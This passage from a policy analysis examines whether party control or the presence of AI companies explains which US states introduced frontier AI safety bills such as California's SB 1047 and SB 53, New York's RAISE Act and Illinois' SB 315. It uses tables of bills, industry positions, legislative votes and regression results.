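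If the presence of AI companies can explain both more bills and fewer, the explanation can fit almost any result. It becomes testable if the two effects come at different stages, with companies' presence first prompting legislators to write bills and later leading them, or their governor, to weaken those bills.

### The states compared

The table counts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon as frontier developers. A major site is a large office or a data center built to train frontier models. Ordinary cloud data centers don't count, because most states have them. The bills come from IAPP's March 2026 tracker, plus SB 1047 and Illinois' SB 315. Party control is for the 2026 sessions.

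| | Headquarters or major site | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| **Democratic control** | California: SB 1047 (vetoed), SB 53 (law)<br>New York: RAISE Act (law)<br>Virginia: HB 713 / SB 365<br>Washington: no frontier bill listed | Illinois: SB 315 (law) and several competing bills<br>Massachusetts: S 2630<br>Connecticut: SB 5 |
| **Divided control** | – | Michigan: HB 4668<br>Vermont: H.341 |
| **Republican control** | Tennessee: HB 1898 / SB 2171 (failed)<br>Texas: no frontier bill listed<br>Louisiana: no frontier bill listed | Utah: HB 286 (failed)<br>Nebraska: LB 1083 |

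Democrats held trifectas in 16 states in 2026 and Republicans in 23, counting Nebraska, where Republicans hold a majority in the officially nonpartisan legislature. Frontier bills appeared in 6 of the 16 Democratic states (38 percent), 3 of the 23 Republican states (13 percent) and 2 of the 11 divided states (18 percent). Democratic states were about three times as likely as Republican ones to have a bill, but if party made no difference, a lead at least this large would still occur by chance about 8 percent of the time.

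Rates of industry presence depend on what counts as a major site, so similar rates would mean little. If Google's offices in Chicago and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, counted, six of the eleven states with bills would have an industry presence instead of four. Michigan is also a borderline case. OpenAI and its partners announced a large data center there in October 2025, but that was four months after Sarah Lightner introduced HB 4668, so the site can't have prompted her bill.

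### The hard cases

California has both a Democratic government and most of the leading AI companies, so its bills don't show which factor matters. Washington State also has a Democratic trifecta, and Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters there. Its five active AI proposals on IAPP's list in March 2026 covered generative AI and automated decisions, but none covered frontier models. Party control and a large local industry together are therefore not enough to produce a frontier bill.

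New York has large AI offices but few headquarters. This did not limit its legislators, because the RAISE Act also applies to developers in San Francisco that sell to New Yorkers. A state's authority over these companies comes mostly from their customers there, which weakens one of the main reasons to expect bills to arise where companies have their headquarters.

Texas has OpenAI's first Stargate data center, in Abilene, but no frontier bill on IAPP's list. One reason is that the Texas Legislature held no regular session in 2026. Texas Republicans don't oppose AI laws in general. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* (2025) reports that Texas had passed more AI legislation that year than any other state. One of those laws, HB 149, covers AI systems of all kinds.

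Tennessee had a frontier bill and is home to xAI's giant computing center in Memphis, but the House sponsor's district and stated reasons don't connect the two. The sponsor, Jason Zachary, represents Knoxville, at the other end of the state. He cited catastrophic risk, children's use of chatbots and the inaction of Congress, all of which apply equally in a state without a data center.

Data centers may be the wrong measure of AI companies' presence in a state. They employ few researchers, and disputes over them are mostly about electricity, water and noise. PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* reports that opposition to them has begun to put pressure on governors who used to be receptive to the industry, including Greg Abbott of Texas. A legislator responding to those complaints will probably write a bill on electricity costs, although general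 anger at AI companies could also help a frontier safety bill.

### Where the industry stood

Companies, investors and trade groups took these positions on the main bills:

| Bill | Positions |
|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | OpenAI, Google, Meta and several venture capital firms against; Elon Musk in favor; Anthropic cautiously favorable after the August amendments |
| California SB 53 | Anthropic in favor; Chamber of Progress, Consumer Technology Association and Silicon Valley Leadership Group against; California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet against unless amended |
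| New York RAISE Act, as passed | Leading the Future, which the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president helped fund, against |
| Utah HB 286 | TechNet against |
| Tennessee SB 2171 | NetChoice against |
| Illinois SB 315 | OpenAI and Anthropic in favor |

Location doesn't predict the companies' positions on these bills well. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, yet they disagreed about California's bills and agreed about the Illinois bill. Anthropic also distinguished between Wiener's two bills. In its letter supporting SB 53, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it preferred disclosure to the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." Gizmodo reports that OpenAI, without naming SB 53, signaled opposition to the regulations California was pursuing.

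Some companies could let trade groups argue for them. Amazon, Google and Meta are among the members of the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association, which both opposed SB 53. The trade groups that wanted further amendments asked that developers get at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. They also cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, in arguing that the bill overlooked small developers.

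Much of the opposition to SB 1047 came from groups with no particular connection to AI. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 19 groups that opposed the bill outright. They included associations of fuel retailers, land title companies and suppliers of traffic barricades, but no leading AI developer under its own name. Coalitions like this oppose many Democratic bills on business, and a large state would have one even if no leading AI developer were based there.

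Trade groups can also oppose bills in states where the industry has few employees, as TechNet did in Utah. A legislator there may therefore hear nearly the same objections as one in California, though with fewer local jobs at stake.

The enacted laws give some support to the idea that local companies weaken bills. California has the most frontier AI companies and the least strict law, New York's law is slightly stricter, and Illinois, where no frontier company is based, is the only one of the three to require outside audits. But Illinois acted last, after OpenAI had stopped resisting such laws and companies were already complying with California's, so timing could also explain this pattern.

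OpenAI's hope that a few large states would set a national standard explains its change of position better than Illinois politics does. OpenAI called this "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A company that expects to be regulated anyway has good reason to prefer the same rules everywhere. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez was more enthusiastic, saying the Illinois bill set "a new standard" for state and federal lawmakers to consider, according to IAPP's *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*.

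### Democrats from technology districts

If local companies turn legislators against these bills, California Democrats from technology districts should have been the most likely to oppose SB 1047. The California State Assembly's journal lists members by name, so we can match their votes to their districts. Nine Democrats represented districts that included part of San Francisco, San Mateo County or Santa Clara County, where most of the leading California developers have their headquarters.

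| Assembly Democrats on SB 1047 | Yes | No | Not voting | Support, all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and Silicon Valley | 8 | 1 | 0 | 89% |
| Rest of California | 38 | 6 | 9 | 72% |

Counting only votes cast, support was 89 percent among Democrats from the technology districts and 86 percent among Democrats from the rest of the state. Excluding the two Democrats who were ill raises support in the rest of the state to 75 percent of members. By any of these measures, Democrats from the technology districts were at least as supportive as their colleagues.

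Matt Haney and Phil Ting, who represented San Francisco, voted yes. So did Marc Berman, whose district included Palo Alto and Mountain View, where Google has its headquarters. Evan Low, who represented Cupertino and Sunnyvale, was the only one in the group to vote no. The other six Democratic opponents represented other areas, including Bakersfield, Sacramento, Anaheim and Irvine. Irvine has a sizable technology industry, but no frontier developer is based in any of these places.

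Nine members are too few for a firm conclusion, since one more no vote would have cut their support from 89 to 78 percent. Their districts are also among the most Democratic in California, so ideology could have offset pressure from local companies. Wiener, a San Francisco senator, was also a neighbor and ally of several of them. The vote does rule out a general revolt by legislators from technology districts.

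Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and Nancy Pelosi, Democrats who represented the Bay Area in Congress, all opposed the bill. Members of Congress may hear more from company executives, or may think that AI is a federal matter. Either way, the same local industry coincided with opposition from these members of Congress and support at the state level.

### How the text spread

California's influence is clearest in the wording of other states' bills. Three versions of the frontier bill have circulated:

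| Version | Bills that follow it |
|---|---|
| Duty not to release an unreasonably risky model, from SB 1047 | The first RAISE Act; Michigan's HB 4668 is closer to this act than to SB 53 |
| Disclosure, from SB 53 | The amended RAISE Act; Massachusetts S 2630; Illinois SB 3312, HB 4799 and SB 315, the last with audits |
| Disclosure plus child safety | Utah HB 286; Tennessee HB 1898; Nebraska LB 1083; Illinois SB 3261 / HB 4705 |

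Botero and Zweifel-Keegan describe a "Sacramento effect", in which rules written in California's capital shape rules elsewhere. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise finds an emerging consensus among California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts on publishing safety frameworks. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a state-led push for a national framework.

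The version with child safety crossed party lines most easily, appearing in three Republican-controlled states as well as Illinois. In IAPP's tracker, all four bills have the same scope and five duties for developers, compared with three for SB 53. This similarity suggests that the four bills were not drafted independently.

Copying weakens both explanations because the eleven states did not act independently. Without Wiener's SB 1047, several of the other bills would probably be very different or not exist. Democratic control and the presence of AI companies may both help explain why SB 1047 arose in California, but later bills needed only a willing sponsor and a text to adapt.

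Shared advocates are a likelier link between the bills in California, Utah and Michigan than geography. The bills haven't simply spread from neighbor to neighbor. None of the three states that border California is on IAPP's list of frontier bills. Three of New York's five neighbors are on it, but two of them, Connecticut and Vermont, put their frontier provisions in much broader AI bills.

### Advocates, authors and legislative time

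Some of the apparent effect of party may come from where advocacy groups choose to work. The Secure AI Project, for example, backed bills in California, Utah and Michigan. If such groups choose states where they expect to win, Democratic states will have more bills partly because advocates thought bills were more likely to pass there.

PYMNTS reports that organizations favoring tougher rules have raised enough money for a sustained presence in statehouses, and that some have support connected to Anthropic. Such funding lets the groups work in several states at once and gives a company a way to influence states where it has no office. A bill's appearance in Nebraska or Tennessee is therefore weaker evidence of local demand than it might seem.

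The presence of AI companies in California may have helped safety bills there mainly by bringing critics and experts within reach of the Legislature, rather than through the companies' lobbying. People who worry about advanced AI have gathered in the same region as the people who build it. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and Redwood Research, all based in Berkeley, registered support for SB 53.

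Individual legislators matter too, because there are so few bills that one determined author can decide whether a state appears in the table. Bores had worked at Palantir and Fiefia at Google before they wrote their bills, so each brought technical experience to a state with few or no frontier AI company headquarters. Washington State has many engineers, but no legislator there had championed frontier AI safety in the same way by March 2026.

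A full-time legislature gives such authors more staff and more months to negotiate. The legislatures of Alaska, California, Hawaii, Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin are usually classified as full-time or close to it. Five of these ten have had frontier bills, compared with six of the other 40. That gap is wider than the one between Democratic and Republican states, and all three laws came from the full-time group.

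Large states usually have full-time legislatures, so the advantage may really come from their size. They also have more legislators, bigger markets and more appeal to advocates. Utah is a counterexample, since Fiefia's bill reached the House floor in a session of less than seven weeks.

### What the statistics can show

No published statistical study appears to isolate frontier safety bills, and there are hardly enough bills for one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) puts frontier and foundation models at 2.9 percent of the state AI bills it tracked that year. If the smallest category in its chart, at 0.4 percent, represents one bill, the frontier category contained about seven.

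Studies of AI legislation in general do find an effect of party. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 bills, looking for combinations of conditions shared by active states or by inactive ones. Two combinations went with high activity: a Democratic-leaning electorate with a younger population, and a Democratic governor with high income per person. California, New York and Illinois fit both.

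So do Maryland, New Jersey and Washington, none of which had a frontier bill on IAPP's list. Denford and colleagues place Michigan and Vermont among the less active states, although each had a frontier bill. Their study didn't include the location of AI companies among its conditions, so it can't show whether party matters more than industry.

Another study, *Investigating the Politics and Content of U.S. State Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, modeled how far AI bills advanced toward becoming law. Its data end before the first of the frontier bills considered here. These results bear most directly on the rival explanations:

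| Condition | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic control of state government | 0.834 | 0.439 |
| State's share of the national economy | 0.322 | 0.097 |
| Professional legislature | −2.117 | 1.181 |
| Neighboring state had adopted an AI law | −0.494 | Not significant |

A positive coefficient means that bills tended to get further. The coefficient for Democratic control is positive, but it is less than twice its standard error and so only weakly significant. The result for the size of a state's economy is much firmer. The coefficient for professional legislatures is negative, which goes against the idea that full-time lawmakers get more AI bills passed, but this result is also weak.

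Economic size and party control together closely match which states have frontier laws. Of the five largest state economies, the three that Democrats control (California, New York and Illinois) have frontier laws, and the two that Republicans control (Texas and Florida) don't. A large market gives a state leverage over national companies, and a Democratic majority can put a bill to a vote despite objections from the White House. But it is easy to find a rule that fits five cases after the fact, so the match is only weak evidence for this explanation.

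Patterns in AI bills generally may also be a poor guide to frontier safety bills. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* finds that AI bills in Democratic states concentrate on funding and economic development, while those in Republican and divided states concentrate on product safety. Frontier safety is closer to product safety, yet all three frontier safety laws come from Democratic states. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) reports that early AI policymaking appeared bipartisan, so patterns from earlier years may no longer hold.

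Three laws are too few to establish much about the role of party or the presence of AI companies. If three of the eleven states with bills were picked at random, all three would be Democratic about 12 percent of the time. And if Utah had passed HB 286, the first four states to enact such a law would have included a Republican state with no frontier AI company headquartered there.
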